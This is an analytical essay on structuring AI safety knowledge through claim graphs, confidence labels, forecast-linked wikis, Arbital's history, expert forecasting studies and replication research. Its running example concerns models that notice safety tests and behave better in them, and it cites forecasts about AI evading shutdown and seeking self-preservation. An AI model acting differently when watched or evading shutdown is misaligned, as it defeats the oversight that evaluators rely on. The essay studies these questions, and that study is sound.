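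The report states confidence in ordinary language, without a fixed scale like the one the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change uses. When experts disagree, it describes the range of opinion. For example, the 2025 edition said that some experts thought people were likely to lose control of AI, some thought this implausible, and others thought it a modest risk that deserved attention because the harm would be so severe. This summary is fair to all of them, but it doesn't identify the cruxes that divide them.

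The MIT AI Risk Repository is a database whose first version, in 2024, contained 777 risks extracted from 43 earlier frameworks. Its team has added to it since. It sorts risks by domain and by cause, which covers whether a human or an AI is responsible, whether the harm is intentional, and whether it occurs before or after deployment. An entry means only that some document described the risk, not that the risk is likely. When two frameworks disagree, the team keeps both in the database without deciding which is right.

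In April 2026 the project added a web tool for exploring this material alongside its other datasets. *Introducing the AI Risk Navigator* (Michaels, Saeri and Slattery, 2026) explains that a user can pick one of 24 subdomains, such as false or misleading information, and see its risks, real incidents and governance documents on one page. The designers call this "co-location rather than synthesis" and leave readers to draw the connections. A policymaker could use the tool to find a risk with many incidents and few rules. However, the designers warn that the governance data leans toward the United States, so an apparent gap may only mean that the rules are elsewhere.

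The third is the yearly shallow review of technical AI safety, which Gavin Leech and a changing group of co-authors have published since 2023. It lists the field's active research agendas, with a short summary of each, the people involved, the funders, recent papers and the theory of change, meaning how the work is supposed to make AI safer. A field for critiques links to the best-known objections. Another field gives the "target case", or how hard the agenda assumes the alignment problem will be, which is the kind of assumption that Cottier and Shah's diagram tried to chart. The agendas have no confidence labels, but the word "shallow" serves as an epistemic status note for the whole review. Leech and his co-authors said in 2023 that they were not specialists in most of the areas and had spent about an hour on each entry.

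### What prose hides and what claims leave out

People who build maps object that prose hides which conclusions depend on which. For example, the summary of the 2026 International AI Safety Report says that models more often distinguish tests from real use, and infers that dangerous capabilities could go undetected before release. The inference also needs something close to claim B, that models behave differently when they notice a test, and a reader can easily miss this gap.

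Prose is also hard to query. If a new experiment overturned B, software could follow the links in a claim graph to every conclusion that relied on it, but somebody would have to reread the reviews to find those conclusions in prose. Elliott and colleagues accepted part of this criticism in 2014, writing that static documents capture only part of the value of the work behind a review. They wanted teams to store the extracted data in shared, structured formats that others could reuse.

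Editors can reply that cutting a finding into single claims removes context and judgment. In the Navigator's data, for example, each incident belongs to a single risk domain, although many incidents span several, so anyone who counts incidents by domain is relying on somebody's choice of domain for each one. Zhuang and Aranguri's result might appear in a graph as "models that recognize a safety test behave better in it", which omits that the experiment used one open model and measured whether it complied with prompts. A careful maintainer could add these qualifications, but enough of them would turn the claim back into a paragraph.

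Structured data also suits medicine better than AI safety. Trials of the same drug often measure the same outcomes, so a database can combine them with little interpretation. Studies of test awareness report how well models classify transcripts, how often they mention a test, or how much their compliance changes. Software can put those numbers side by side, but an editor has to decide whether they measure the same thing.

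## The case for linking claims to forecasts

People who favor prediction-linked wikis argue that a confidence label means little until someone can score it. Nobody can show that an editor was wrong to call the evidence for a claim "fairly strong", and a label of 0.6 is no easier to check without an outcome to compare it with. Proponents would attach a question about a future event to each important claim, so that readers could eventually check the site's calibration.

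### Turning claim C into a question

To score claim C from the running example, that behavioral tests understate how badly models act in use, the editors first need a question with a date and a measure. They could base one on OpenAI's simulations of deployment, described earlier: "For the first frontier model that OpenAI releases in 2027, will misbehavior in ChatGPT traffic be at least 1.5 times as frequent as OpenAI predicted before release, in 11 or more of its 20 categories?" Comparing ordinary safety tests with real use would be less fair, because honeypots tempt models and may well produce more misbehavior than everyday requests do, even if models hide some of it during tests.

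The rule for settling the question would name a source, such as figures that OpenAI publishes by June 30, 2028, and would cancel the question if no figures appear. Otherwise, missing figures would count as a no, and forecasters would partly be predicting whether OpenAI publishes them.

Suppose five forecasters answer 15, 20, 30, 35 and 60 percent. The page would show the median, 30 percent, next to the author's 0.6 for C, with the date and the number of forecasters. The two numbers can differ without contradiction, because tests could understate misbehavior, but by less than the question requires. If the answer is yes, the median gets a Brier score of (0.3 − 1)² = 0.49, and the forecaster who said 60 percent gets 0.16. If the answer is no, the scores are 0.09 and 0.36.

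The author then revises C. This works best if the author has written down beforehand how likely a yes would be if C were true and if it were false. Say the author chose 45 percent and 7.5 percent. The overall chance of a yes is then 0.6 × 0.45 + 0.4 × 0.075 = 0.30, in line with the forecasters. The outcome changes the label as follows:

- After a yes: (0.6 × 0.45) ÷ 0.30 = 0.9
- After a no: (0.6 × 0.55) ÷ 0.70 ≈ 0.47

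An author who picks these numbers after seeing the outcome can explain away any result.

### Why the score rewards honesty

Forecasters may be tempted to exaggerate in order to look decisive, or to hedge in order to look safe. The Brier score discourages both. Someone who believes that the chance of a yes is p, but reports r, should expect a score of:

p(1 − r)² + (1 − p)r² = (r − p)² + p(1 − p)

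The forecaster can't change p(1 − p), which depends only on how uncertain the event is. The other term is zero when r equals p and grows as the report moves away from the belief. A forecaster who believes 0.7 expects a score of 0.21 for reporting 0.7, 0.25 for reporting 0.9 and 0.30 for reporting certainty. Lower scores are better, so forecasters get their best expected score by reporting what they believe.

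Some plausible scoring rules don't encourage honest reports. If the penalty were the absolute difference between the reported probability r and the outcome, a forecaster who believed a claim was 70% likely would expect a penalty of 0.7 − 0.4r and would do best by reporting 1. Even the Brier score stops encouraging honesty in a contest with a single prize, where a forecaster may have a better chance of winning by giving a few extreme answers and hoping they turn out to be right.

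### Near-term signs of distant claims

Some claims are too distant to score, such as the claim that AI will cause an existential catastrophe by 2100. For these, a site can use conditional questions about how likely the distant event is if some nearer event happens.

The Forecasting Research Institute (FRI), whose chief scientist is the psychologist Philip Tetlock, has done most to develop this approach. Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, in *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, give the example of Alice, who puts the chance of catastrophe at 20 percent. She sees a 35 percent chance that AI will show by 2030 that it can copy itself and avoid shutdown. If it does, her estimate will rise to 28 percent, and if it doesn't, her estimate will fall to 15.7 percent. The two branches average out to her current view:

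0.35 × 28 + 0.65 × 15.7 ≈ 20

FRI uses "value of information" to mean how much someone expects an answer to change their belief, which is narrower than how much it would improve a decision. It often reports this as a percentage of the maximum, which is what the person would learn from an oracle who knew whether the catastrophe would happen. A dramatic event can score poorly because it is unlikely. For example, the median skeptic in the study by Rosenberg and colleagues would raise their estimate of the risk from 0.1 to 1.3 percent if AI killed large and growing numbers of people in two separate events by 2030. But the skeptics thought this so unlikely that they expected to learn almost nothing from the question.

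Conditional forecasts are also easy to misread as advice. In *The AI Forecasting Agenda*, the blogger Scott Alexander (2026) points out that an economy may do badly after a party wins an election because a bad economy helped it win. Similarly, strict AI regulation in 2030 might correlate with higher risk because alarming events had prompted governments to act. A claim graph could record the regulation as evidence of danger, but a funder shouldn't conclude from this that regulation is harmful.

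#### Finding better questions

*Conditional Trees* (McCaslin, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2024) tested whether interviews could produce more informative questions than those already on forecasting sites. The team asked 21 experts on AI and existential risk, and three superforecasters, for plausible events that would substantially change their estimates of the risk of extinction from AI by 2100. A conditional tree arranges such events in branches, each with its own probability. The team turned the answers into 75 questions with exact rules for deciding the outcome, then had eight superforecasters estimate how likely each event was and how it would change their estimate of the risk.

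The team then compared 13 of its questions with the ten AI questions that had attracted the most forecasters on two sites. Nine of the 13 scored higher than all ten. Among questions that settle by 2030, those from the interviews were nine times as informative on average (p = 0.025). One of the best was whether AI systems will, by 2030, cut off a sizeable share of some country's people from voting, their assets, housing or the internet. It scored 3.55 percent of the maximum, compared with 0.28 percent for the best of the popular questions. An editor who links a claim to an already popular question may therefore add very little.

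The popular questions were a fairly weak comparison, since forecasting sites don't select questions for how informative they are about extinction. The scores also measure how much eight people expected to change their minds, and McCaslin and colleagues want to check, starting in 2030, whether forecasters actually do. They acknowledge that the method is labor-intensive, and suggest fewer questions per interview and more use of language models.

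### What divides the worried from the unworried

Rosenberg and colleagues used the same kind of question to study a disagreement. In April and May 2023 they ran an adversarial collaboration, in which opponents work together to find evidence that would change their minds. The participants were 11 experts in the field who were concerned about AI and 11 skeptics, nine of them superforecasters and two of them experts. Over eight weeks the median skeptic spent 80 hours on the project and the median concerned participant spent 31. The two groups debated online and held regular calls in which each summarized the other's position. Both could do this well by the end, so simple misunderstanding is an unlikely explanation for their disagreement.

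At the start, the median concerned participant put the risk of existential catastrophe from AI by 2100 at 25 percent, and the median skeptic put it at 0.10 percent. At the end, the medians were 20 and 0.12 percent. Six concerned participants had lowered their estimates, but three of them attributed this to the growing policy response to AI.

The participants and researchers came up with about 250 possible cruxes. Participants made ten-minute forecasts on 33 of them and more careful ones on four. The best question for reducing disagreement was whether METR or a similar group would conclude by the end of 2030 that leading models can plan their own replication, acquire resources and evade shutdown outside the laboratory.

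Most of the disagreement would remain after its best near-term question was answered, as one typical pair shows. The skeptic put the risk at 0.20 percent and the concerned participant at 22.9 percent, a gap of 22.7 points. If the answer were yes, the gap would widen to about 30 points, because the concerned participant would become much more worried and the skeptic hardly more. If it were no, the gap would narrow to about 19 points. The pair's combined forecast gave yes a 22 percent chance, so the plain weighted average of the two gaps is about 21.7 points. Rosenberg and colleagues, who score disagreement on a logarithmic scale, report 21.48 points, about 5 percent less than the original gap.

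There is a mathematical reason to expect small effects. A skeptic who puts the risk at 0.1 percent can't consistently see more than a 10 percent chance of later putting it above 1 percent, because the average of their possible future estimates would then exceed their current one. The researchers also didn't ask how people would react if several cruxes resolved the same way, which might matter more than any single crux.

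The two camps also wanted to know different things. Among questions that settle by 2030, each camp was most interested in whether people it already trusted would change their minds. For the skeptics these were superforecasters, and for the concerned they were well-known alignment researchers. If at least three of five named researchers said that their estimate of the risk had halved, the median concerned participant would lower their own estimate to 6 percent, while the median skeptic's wouldn't change. Some popular topics had no value to the median person in either group, including whether US economic growth would average 4 percent and whether the government would require testing before deployment. A wiki with a single list of cruxes would hide the differences between the camps.

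The gap narrowed when the researchers asked about the next thousand years and a wider set of bad outcomes, including very low well-being and a halving of the population. The concerned group's median was 40 percent and the skeptics' was 30 percent. The concerned group's median date for AI displacing humans as the main force shaping the future was 2045, while the skeptics' was 2450. So part of the groups' apparent disagreement about whether AI is dangerous is about timing.

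### A standing panel

FRI also regularly surveys AI experts, superforecasters and the public, as *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025) describes. The survey can repeat a question, so readers can see how estimates change. Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports that in the eighth wave, panelists updated their answers to a question from the first wave in 2025.

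The tenth wave, from June and July 2026, used conditional questions about the benefits of AI. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts Forecast Rapid AI Progress Could Bring Health and Wealth Without Happiness* reports the results. The median expert expects 1.65 million deaths from tuberculosis, HIV/AIDS and malaria in 2050 if AI progress is slow, and 500,000 if it is rapid. The median forecast for US life expectancy in 2100 is 85 years with slow progress and 95 with rapid progress. But most median forecasts of global life satisfaction in 2040 are between about 5.5 and 5.6 out of 10, whether progress is slow or fast. In a claim graph based on these forecasts, the pace of AI progress would be a crux for claims about health but not for claims about happiness.

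### How good have AI forecasts been?

Linking claims to forecasts makes more sense if the forecasts are good, and on most subjects they seem to be. EconoTimes' *Study Finds Collective Forecasts Tracked Outcomes Across 12 Domains* (2026) reports an analysis of about one million settled questions and contracts on four platforms. The forecast probabilities generally matched how often events happened, although they were biased in some highly consequential areas.

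Forecasters have struggled to predict AI progress. *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (Benjamin Todd, 2026) compares 18 months of forecasts with what happened. Superforecasters and the public underestimated progress the most. AI experts underestimated it less, while company leaders somewhat overestimated it. Todd, who sits on FRI's panel, expected faster progress than most but still greatly underestimated results on two benchmarks, FrontierMath (very hard mathematics problems) and LiveCodeBench Pro (competitive programming).

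| What people forecast | Forecast | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath score | Todd: 32% by the end of 2026 | 94% by September 2026 |
| LiveCodeBench Pro score | Todd: 23% by the end of 2026 | 53% by the end of 2025 |
| Length of task that AI completes 80% of the time, measured in human working time | Most forecasters: 3 hours by the end of 2026 | Reached in April 2026 |
| Combined annualized revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic | Superforecasters: $90 billion by the end of 2026 | $100 billion by July 2026 |

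Mathematics produced the biggest surprise. In a December 2024 survey, more than 1,000 AI researchers gave a median date of about 2054 for AI to solve a major open problem, such as one of the seven Millennium Prize problems, which each carried a million-dollar prize. Todd reports that AI seems to have solved one in September 2026. Todd had given this a 7 percent chance of happening by the end of 2027. Alexander reports that a few months beforehand, top human and AI forecasters gave it a 5 percent chance of happening in 2026. A 5 percent forecast that comes true gets a Brier score of 0.9025, close to the worst possible score of 1.

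These misses are evidence against trusting the numbers, but they also support recording them. Todd's forecasts were specific enough to reveal two mistakes, which a claim that AI was "advancing quickly" would not have done. Todd had expected the faster progress since 2024 to fall partway back to the older trend, and had treated a rise from 2 to 4 percent on a benchmark as a small step, when on a logarithmic curve it is as large as a rise from 10 to 20 percent. Todd corrected both mistakes by the end of 2025 and reports more accurate forecasts since.

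The misses aren't independent, though, because several of these forecasts depended on the same trend in AI capabilities. One wrong assumption about that trend could make them all wrong. A wiki that scored a hundred such questions would therefore have much less evidence about its calibration than one that scored a hundred independent questions.

The choice of forecasts matters as well. AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026) tracks prominent public predictions, and by September only one of the five that had settled was correct. The misses included Elon Musk's prediction that AI would be smarter than any human by the end of 2025. But five is a tiny sample, the predictions were deliberately bold, and grading them at a deadline counts one that comes true a year late the same as one that never does. Todd would read company leaders more generously, assuming that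 what they expect in six months will take six to 18 months.

In *Grading AI 2027’s 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) compared the pace of AI progress with their scenario of rapid AI development, instead of counting correct predictions. They found that quantitative progress had run at about 65 percent of the scenario's speed, and raised this to about 75 percent in July. But the scenario underestimated how much the largest AI company would earn. According to Todd, it projected $38 billion a year in September 2026, when Anthropic was earning about $65 billion.

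Success at predicting AI capabilities may not carry over to the claims about politics and institutions that AI safety also depends on. *Forecasting alpha is running out* (Nardo, 2026) reviews Daniel Kokotajlo's predictions in *What 2026 Looks Like*. The technical predictions mostly held up, including that chatbots would develop into agents, but most of the predictions about politics, geopolitics and culture did not. A prediction-linked wiki should therefore report calibration separately for each subject, so that a good record on benchmarks doesn't lend credibility to its claims about governments.

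### Claims that settle late or never

The main objection to linking claims to forecasts is that the most important claims resolve too late or not at all. For example, nobody would be alive to score a correct forecast of human extinction. Editors therefore have to use proxy questions, which can diverge from the claims they stand for.

The adversarial collaboration had this problem. Both groups cared about instrumental convergence, the idea that AI systems with different goals will tend to seek the same means, such as resources and self-preservation. But the question about it, which required four peer-reviewed demonstrations, would not have changed the median person's view in either group. One participant wrote that the answer depended so much on who was judging that the forecast was "essentially meaningless". A skeptic noted that models might barely meet all three conditions in the METR question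 without being dangerous. People who fear AI may also imagine a more alarming way for a question to resolve yes than people who don't, so two forecasters can answer the same question with different events in mind.

Supporters can reply that a weak proxy is still useful if the page's author states how weak it is, as in the earlier example, by writing down in advance how each answer would change C. Using several proxies for one claim also reduces the effect of a badly worded one. But neither practice produces strong evidence where none exists, and the 5 percent result suggests that near-term evidence about extinction is scarce.

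Editors could also ask what well-informed people will believe later. One question in the collaboration was whether, in 2030, the median superforecaster would put the risk of extinction from AI at 5 percent or more. This question can be resolved in 2030 and is closely related to the claim, but forecasters who answer it are predicting opinion, which can be wrong for decades. According to *About FRI*, the Forecasting Research Institute is working on ways to reward truthful forecasts about the distant future.

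In the Forecasting Research Institute's 2022 tournament on existential risk, the median AI expert put the chance of human extinction from AI by 2100 at 3 percent, and the median superforecaster put it at 0.38 percent. One way to choose between such long-term forecasts is to trust the group with the better short-term record. The institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* compared superforecasters with experts across all the tournament's subjects, on 38 questions that had settled by mid-2025, and found them about equally accurate. The record so far gives readers little reason to prefer either group's estimate of extinction.

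Cost is becoming less of an obstacle. Alexander notes that a team of superforecasters costs thousands of dollars and takes weeks. AI systems now do about as well on ordinary questions. The Forecasting Research Institute reports this for its own benchmark in *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench*. Wilson (2026), in *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*, found that ten professional forecasters beat a team of the ten best AI systems by 0.26 points per question, a margin well within chance (p = 0.935). With AI forecasts, editors could afford many proxies per claim and update them often.

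The questions AI safety most needs answered are among those on which AI forecasters have done worst. About a year before Alexander's article, FRI found that AI systems were significantly worse at conditional questions than at ordinary ones. Experts at FRI thought the systems were still behind top superforecasters, but they expect gradual improvement. To study causal forecasts, FRI is using Freeciv, a strategy game in which researchers can reload a saved game, change one thing and see what happens.

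### Links already in use

Several sites have connected written claims to forecasts. Arbital, a former site for explaining mathematics and AI safety, let readers assign probabilities to individual claims. LessWrong has let authors embed questions from forecasting sites in their posts, so readers can see the current estimate beside the argument.

A closer example for AI risk is *Conditional Trees* (2024), a series on the forecasting site Metaculus that FRI built from its interview study. Visitors can forecast whether AI will reduce the human population below 5,000 before 2100, forecast four nearer-term indicators, and say how each indicator would change their first answer. A claim graph would need these parts to represent one distant claim and the evidence beneath it. The series runs until 2100, but the indicators resolve sooner.

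Outside AI safety, Bright Line Watch's *July 2026 AI forecasts and rationales* (2026) shows how a reference page might present forecasts. Bright Line Watch, a group of political scientists who monitor American democracy, puts forecasts from Metaculus and three AI systems on one page, with expert forecasts for six of the events. Readers can open the AI systems' reasons and filter the questions by whether they have resolved. The page also gives the date of the Metaculus forecasts (August 11) and the date the group checked the outcomes (August 19). Without those dates, a reader could mistake a forecast made before an event for one made with knowledge of it.

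## The case against formal structure

Argument maps, living reviews and prediction-linked wikis depend on people doing extra work, and a full claim graph requires the most. Someone has to split prose into claims, label each one and link it to the others. Skeptics expect too few people to keep doing this, because the work is slow, mostly benefits other people, and often has to be done before the ideas are clear enough to formalize.

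### Why people avoid structure

An influential version of this argument comes from software design. In *Formality Considered Harmful*, Shipman and Marshall (1999) drew on their experience building interactive systems and working with their users. They attributed a number of unexpected difficulties to users being unwilling or unable to make the structure of their work explicit. These users rejected or worked around software that required it. Some of the paper's material concerns direct ancestors of the claim graph, including Kunz and Rittel's issue-based systems and an argument scheme covered in *Pushing Toulmin Too Far*, a report Marshall co-wrote.

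One problem with claim graphs is the effort needed to add to them. A researcher who has just finished an experiment on test awareness can describe it in a blog post. To add it to a claim graph, the researcher must also learn the notation, search for existing claims, decide whether the result supports one of them or only a narrower version, choose a type of link and assign a confidence number. The effort grows with the graph. Even 40 cruxes, about as many as Longterm Wiki planned, make 40 × 39 ÷ 2 = 780 pairs that might need a link. Most pairs need only a glance, but adding another crux creates 40 more to consider.

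Tacit knowledge, which someone can use but can't easily put into words, is hard to encode however much time people have. An experienced evaluator might rightly distrust a test because its transcripts read oddly, but be unable to name a false premise. A claim graph records stated reasons, so the evaluator has to invent a reason or leave the doubt out.

Formal systems also tend to require structure too early. Anyone who entered claim B before Zhuang and Aranguri's experiment had to commit to one wording and one number for what turned out to be two claims. *Tenfold*, a retrospective from Ink & Switch, a research lab that designs software tools, describes the worst case, in which the structure doesn't exist yet and the software makes the user enter "bogus information."

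A structure that suits one task can also hinder another. Cottier and Shah's loosely defined arrows were enough to show which research an assumption favors, but MTAIR's team needed stricter ones to calculate probabilities. A funder might want claims grouped by the research they justify, and an evaluator might want them grouped by model and type of test. Whoever builds the graph often has to choose its structure before knowing who will use it.

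Even people who can do the encoding may have little reason to. Grudin, in *Why CSCW Applications Fail* (1988), looked at software for computer-supported cooperative work (CSCW), which had consistently fallen far short of expectations despite heavy investment. One cause was that the people who had to do extra work to support the software were not the people who benefited from it. A claim graph has the same problem, because the researcher who adds a finding already knows it, and the people who gain are newcomers and funders. Researchers also get citations for writing papers but almost nothing for adding a well-chosen link to somebody else's graph.

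These are designers' reflections on the software of their time, and they don't establish how much effort is too much. Shipman and Marshall also accept that no computer system can do without formal structure. They ask designers to require only as much as suits the users' goals and situation, which allows for a claim graph that requires little of its contributors.

### Arbital

Arbital, the site where readers could put probabilities on claims, was the most ambitious attempt to build such a system for AI safety. It was Eliezer Yudkowsky's idea and combined an encyclopedia, a debating system and a blogging site. In the 2017 LessWrong post *What's up with Arbital?* and in replies to its comments, the founder who ran the site explained what had gone wrong. The plan had been to work out how people should talk when seeking the truth, build a platform for that kind of talk, and then grow it.

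The team tried explanations of mathematics first. It contacted forums and individuals, and Yudkowsky promoted the site on Facebook. This produced some decent pages on abstract algebra but attracted too few writers. A good explanation of three to five pages might take ten hours to write, so the founder thought paying for them wouldn't scale. On Stack Overflow, where programmers answer each other's questions, an answer takes much less time than an explanation and earns more credit, which comes at once. The team still had ideas to try when it gave up, but it worried that a site built for explanations would be hard to turn into one for debates, which it considered more important.

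Debates ran into a similar problem. People loved the idea, but the founder slowly realized that they imagined somebody else writing the content while they read some of it and perhaps left a comment. The founder didn't want to write it either, and compared this reluctance to gravity, a fact about people that no software would change.

Almost from the start, the Arbital team ruled out a tree of arguments, in which each assertion branches into support, objections and rebuttals. It thought such trees were hard to read and laborious to create and maintain. Instead it built claims, which were single statements that an author could put in a blog post and readers could vote on. Other posts could reuse a claim along with its discussion. When the team announced Arbital's shift to discussion, it also hoped to encourage people to use probabilities and state their cruxes. It considered a way to organize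 comments around cruxes but never built it.

Arbital's founder called its claims feature "moderately successful" but gave no figures. If that is right, one of the better parts of Arbital was a set of separate claims that readers could vote on. The team chose not to build an argument structure to connect them.

One commenter called Arbital an expensive way to test demand. The founder's account doesn't include how much money Arbital spent, but the team had three full-time programmers when it turned to debates, and the founder says it worked on the platform for two years. If the team was that size throughout, it would have used six programmer-years.

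#### The commenters' explanation

Several commenters had a simpler explanation, that outsiders couldn't get in. They understood Arbital to be a closed beta, an unfinished product open only to chosen users. One asked how to contribute and was told about a waiting list, and another tried to create an account and failed. Visitors could vote on claims and write pages, but the site might not list their pages in its feed, and by default the owner of a page had to approve any comments they proposed. One reader who wanted to reply to a post found no text box and answered on Facebook instead. Some pages took up to 30 seconds to load. A former participant in Citizendium, a failed encyclopedia project, thought the key difference from Wikipedia and Stack Overflow was how easily anyone could contribute to those sites.

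Some of these barriers were deliberate. Arbital had decided to grow slowly through invitations because its team feared an "Eternal September", when newcomers arrive faster than they can learn a forum's norms. In *What's up with Arbital?* the founder replied that registration now worked, but conceded that the team had worried about trolls too early and had probably missed at least one good moment to open the site. The founder thought a bigger problem was that the team couldn't decide what users should do once they arrived.

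The founder also pointed out that the team had approached people who were excited about the platform and already blogged a lot. A wider invitation would have reached less willing people. This is a fair point about enthusiasm, but it overlooks what writers get in return. By the founder's own reasoning, people contribute more readily when they get credit quickly, and writers could get little credit on a site that outsiders found hard to enter. The two explanations therefore support each other, and we can't learn from Arbital how many people would have contributed to an open site.

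The structure did suit one author, Yudkowsky, who had asked for all of the features, used nearly all of them, and wrote about a quarter of a million words on the site. The founder moved on to plan a blogging platform that would attract users first and improve their discussions later.

#### The move to LessWrong

The original Arbital project ended in 2017. By February 2025 nobody could register or log in, and LessWrong's team worked with the Machine Intelligence Research Institute to move the public pages to LessWrong. *Arbital has been imported to LessWrong* explains which features were carried over. The team brought claims back partly because LessWrong used to have a nearly identical feature, made with the research organization Ought. Authors created a yes-or-no question on another site and pasted its link into a post, where readers could click to add a prediction. When Ought shut down the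 service that ran the feature, LessWrong kept the old questions but stopped accepting predictions.

LessWrong imported Arbital's page relationships, subject prerequisites and guided reading paths in a limited, read-only form. They still appear on the imported pages, but authors can't add them to new ones. So LessWrong again kept the labels in active use while preserving most of the structure only on old pages.

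It is unclear whether many people use the revived claims. The announcement came too early to include usage figures, and the only reader who commented there on the new feature criticized its logo. LessWrong's editor guide covers embedding charts from Metaculus and markets from Manifold, another forecasting site, but doesn't mention claims. The omission is weak evidence of light use, since anyone can edit the guide and parts of it may be out of date.

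### A project that stopped before it had users

*Research + Reality Graphing to Support AI Policy (and more)* describes a much smaller attempt. Its author spent one to two months on a graph whose nodes were policy proposals, claims, research questions and variables. The proposals included regulations on interpretability (the study of how models work inside) and limits on AI collaboration between the United States and China. A researcher could start from a proposal and find the main arguments, replies and open questions, along with findings that published reviews omit for lack of space. The author thought the graph could plausibly cut the time a literature review takes by more than half, but had no users to test this estimate with.

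The author had talked with people on similar projects, including MTAIR, and worried that the projects' emphasis on collecting and modeling probabilities would keep them from attracting enough contributors. This graph would be for sharing ideas first, with room to add numbers later. The author also considered paying for upkeep: a research organization might employ about 20 interns and junior researchers as a "librarian corps", supervised by at most one full-time senior person.

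The Long-Term Future Fund rejected the author's grant application for the project. The author had already spent years on projects that "ultimately nobody cared about" and decided to stop. A commenter consoled the author by saying that similar tools had "consumed many years of brilliant lives - usually with marginal results."

The unfinished graph had some of the problems that Shipman and Marshall describe. Some claims were more detailed than others, and many links were placeholders that the author hadn't defined. The free program used to draw it also didn't seem to let several people edit at once. None of this shows whether policy researchers would have used a finished version.

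### Doubts inside Longterm Wiki

Longterm Wiki's own strategy memo names five ways the project could fail. Two of them would remain even if contributors were plentiful.

One objection is that decision-makers rely on their networks and on calls, not on wikis. A grantmaker who wants to know whether research on model internals is promising can call someone who does it, ask follow-up questions, and hear doubts that the person wouldn't publish. *Research + Reality Graphing to Support AI Policy (and more)* makes the related point that a researcher with enough prestige or connections may be able to talk to someone who has already done the reading. A wiki would then be most useful to people without connections. They may deserve the help, but they are less likely to control budgets, which matters if the project is meant to change research priorities.

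The memo's other objection is that structure gives false precision. Suppose one editor labels a claim 0.6 after weighing a dozen studies, and another enters 0.6 because the form had an empty field. The two labels look equally well considered. In prose, the second editor might have written "unclear" or nothing. Ozzie Gooen has warned that an uncited percentage on the wiki might be an AI model's guess, which suggests that the problem is not just hypothetical. Editors could add a range and a note about the evidence to each number, but encoding would then take even more work.

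### Adding the structure later

A promising reply to the skeptics is to let people write however they like and have editors add structure afterward. Shipman and Marshall recommended a similar approach, with software that helps people formalize their material in stages and recognizes structure nobody has declared. Ink & Switch call the gradual approach "formality on demand". In the running example, researchers would publish papers and posts about test awareness as they do now. An editor would extract and link the claims, and would split B only when a result like Zhuang and Aranguri's made the split useful.

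Having editors encode published texts largely solves the problem of premature structure, and researchers wouldn't have to learn the notation. It helps less with tacit knowledge, because an editor usually knows less about a finding than the person who made it. People also quickly forget their reasons, as happened with one of the arrows in Cottier and Shah's diagram. An editor who finds such a gap has to guess or ask the author, and asking gives the author back some of the work the system was meant to spare them. Someone also has to pay the editors, unless AI systems can do most of the encoding cheaply.

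### What has survived

Some structured references in AI safety have lasted, and they require much less of their contributors. AISafety.info, for example, is a question-and-answer site for people new to the subject. A contributor can explain one point in prose without deciding how it bears on every other question.

Forum tags require even less. On LessWrong, a tag groups posts on a subject, and its page doubles as a wiki article. Tagging a post takes seconds and helps readers find it, so an author who tags a post gets some of the benefit. Writing and judging the articles takes more effort, and LessWrong has had trouble encouraging it. According to *Arbital has been imported to LessWrong*, a system that let readers vote on individual edits "didn't quite work out", and the team replaced it with likes for whole pages. At the launch, a commenter noticed that the tag for rationality quotes covered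 136 pages but had a score of zero. Someone who had helped rate the pages replied that much of the existing score came from two people going through the list.

The same announcement introduced Arbital's "lenses", tabs that hold different versions of a page and avoid some of the problems with a single fixed structure. Someone who dislikes an article can write another lens without overwriting the first, and readers' likes determine the order of the lenses. A programmer and a newcomer could each have a version that suits them. A commenter explaining the purpose of lenses wrote that the central problem of any wiki is deciding which edits to accept, but added in a footnote that this comes after solving the problem of "does anyone care about this wiki?"

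Each tag or short answer is useful by itself, unlike a link in a claim graph. A tag helps people find a post even if the next post has none. A link from A and B to C is of little use until someone has written and checked all three claims. The surviving systems therefore show that people will maintain some kinds of structure, but they are weak evidence that people would maintain a full claim graph.

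### Failed products and failed ideas

Supporters can also reply that a bad product proves little about the idea behind it. Arbital was slow and hard to join, and its developers were unsure what they wanted from users. Any of these problems could have made a good idea fail. The founder remained fairly optimistic about another explanation site if someone had a good strategy for finding writers. Work on the policy graph stopped before it had an audience. Neither project measured whether people who read a claim graph understood a subject better than people who read ordinary prose.

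But the skeptics' narrower point, that it is hard to get people to do the extra work, holds up well. The problem appears in projects with different designs and software, which makes it hard to blame each failure only on that project's own mistakes. Grudin described it almost three decades before Arbital's founder did. Anyone who starts a new claim graph should assume that volunteers won't fill it. A fairer trial than Arbital would be to pay a few editors to maintain a small graph on one disputed question, such as whether test awareness distorts safety tests, let anyone read and comment from the first day, and count how many readers return on their own.

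## Do confidence labels predict which claims hold up?

Paying editors to label claims is worthwhile only if the labels help readers tell which claims will hold up under further research. Nobody seems to have tested this on a large set of AI safety claims, but in other fields people have rated thousands of claims, and researchers have later checked some of them.

The largest such test is Systematizing Confidence in Open Research and Evidence (SCORE), a program funded by DARPA, the US military's research agency. The Center for Open Science's *Large-Scale Collaboration Releases New Findings on Research Credibility* (2026) summarizes the results, released in April 2026. The program's 865 researchers drew claims from 3,900 papers in the social and behavioral sciences. Groups of people and computer systems scored how likely claims were to replicate, meaning that a study of the same question with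 new data would get a similar answer. Other researchers then tried to replicate a small share of the claims.

### What counts as replicating

*Investigating the replicability of the social and behavioural sciences* (Tyner et al., 2026) reports attempts to replicate 274 claims from 164 papers. Of these claims, 55 percent replicated by the most common criterion, a statistically significant result with the same pattern as the original. Some papers supplied several claims, and the figure is 49 percent when each paper counts once. The median effect size, expressed as a correlation, fell from 0.25 in the original studies to 0.10 in the replications.

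The replication rate depends heavily on the criterion. Tyner and colleagues applied 13 criteria and got rates between 28.6 and 74.8 percent. The highest rate came from pooling the old data with the new, which counts the original result as evidence for itself. If the claims had all been labeled 0.5, the labels would look too high by the strictest criterion and too low by the most lenient. An editor who labels a claim 0.7 therefore has to specify what would settle it, as a prediction-linked wiki does.

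As part of SCORE, one team also repeated the original analyses of 143 papers and got at least approximately the same result for 74 percent. For another 100 papers, at least five analysts each reanalyzed the data in whatever way they thought reasonable. They reached the original conclusion in 74 percent of the reanalyses, but only 34 percent gave nearly the same effect size. According to the Center for Open Science, the program's measures of credibility were only weakly related to one another. Similarly, another team might get identical numbers from Zhuang and Aranguri's original data on how a model interprets a test but find no effect with new prompts, and one label can't express both outcomes.

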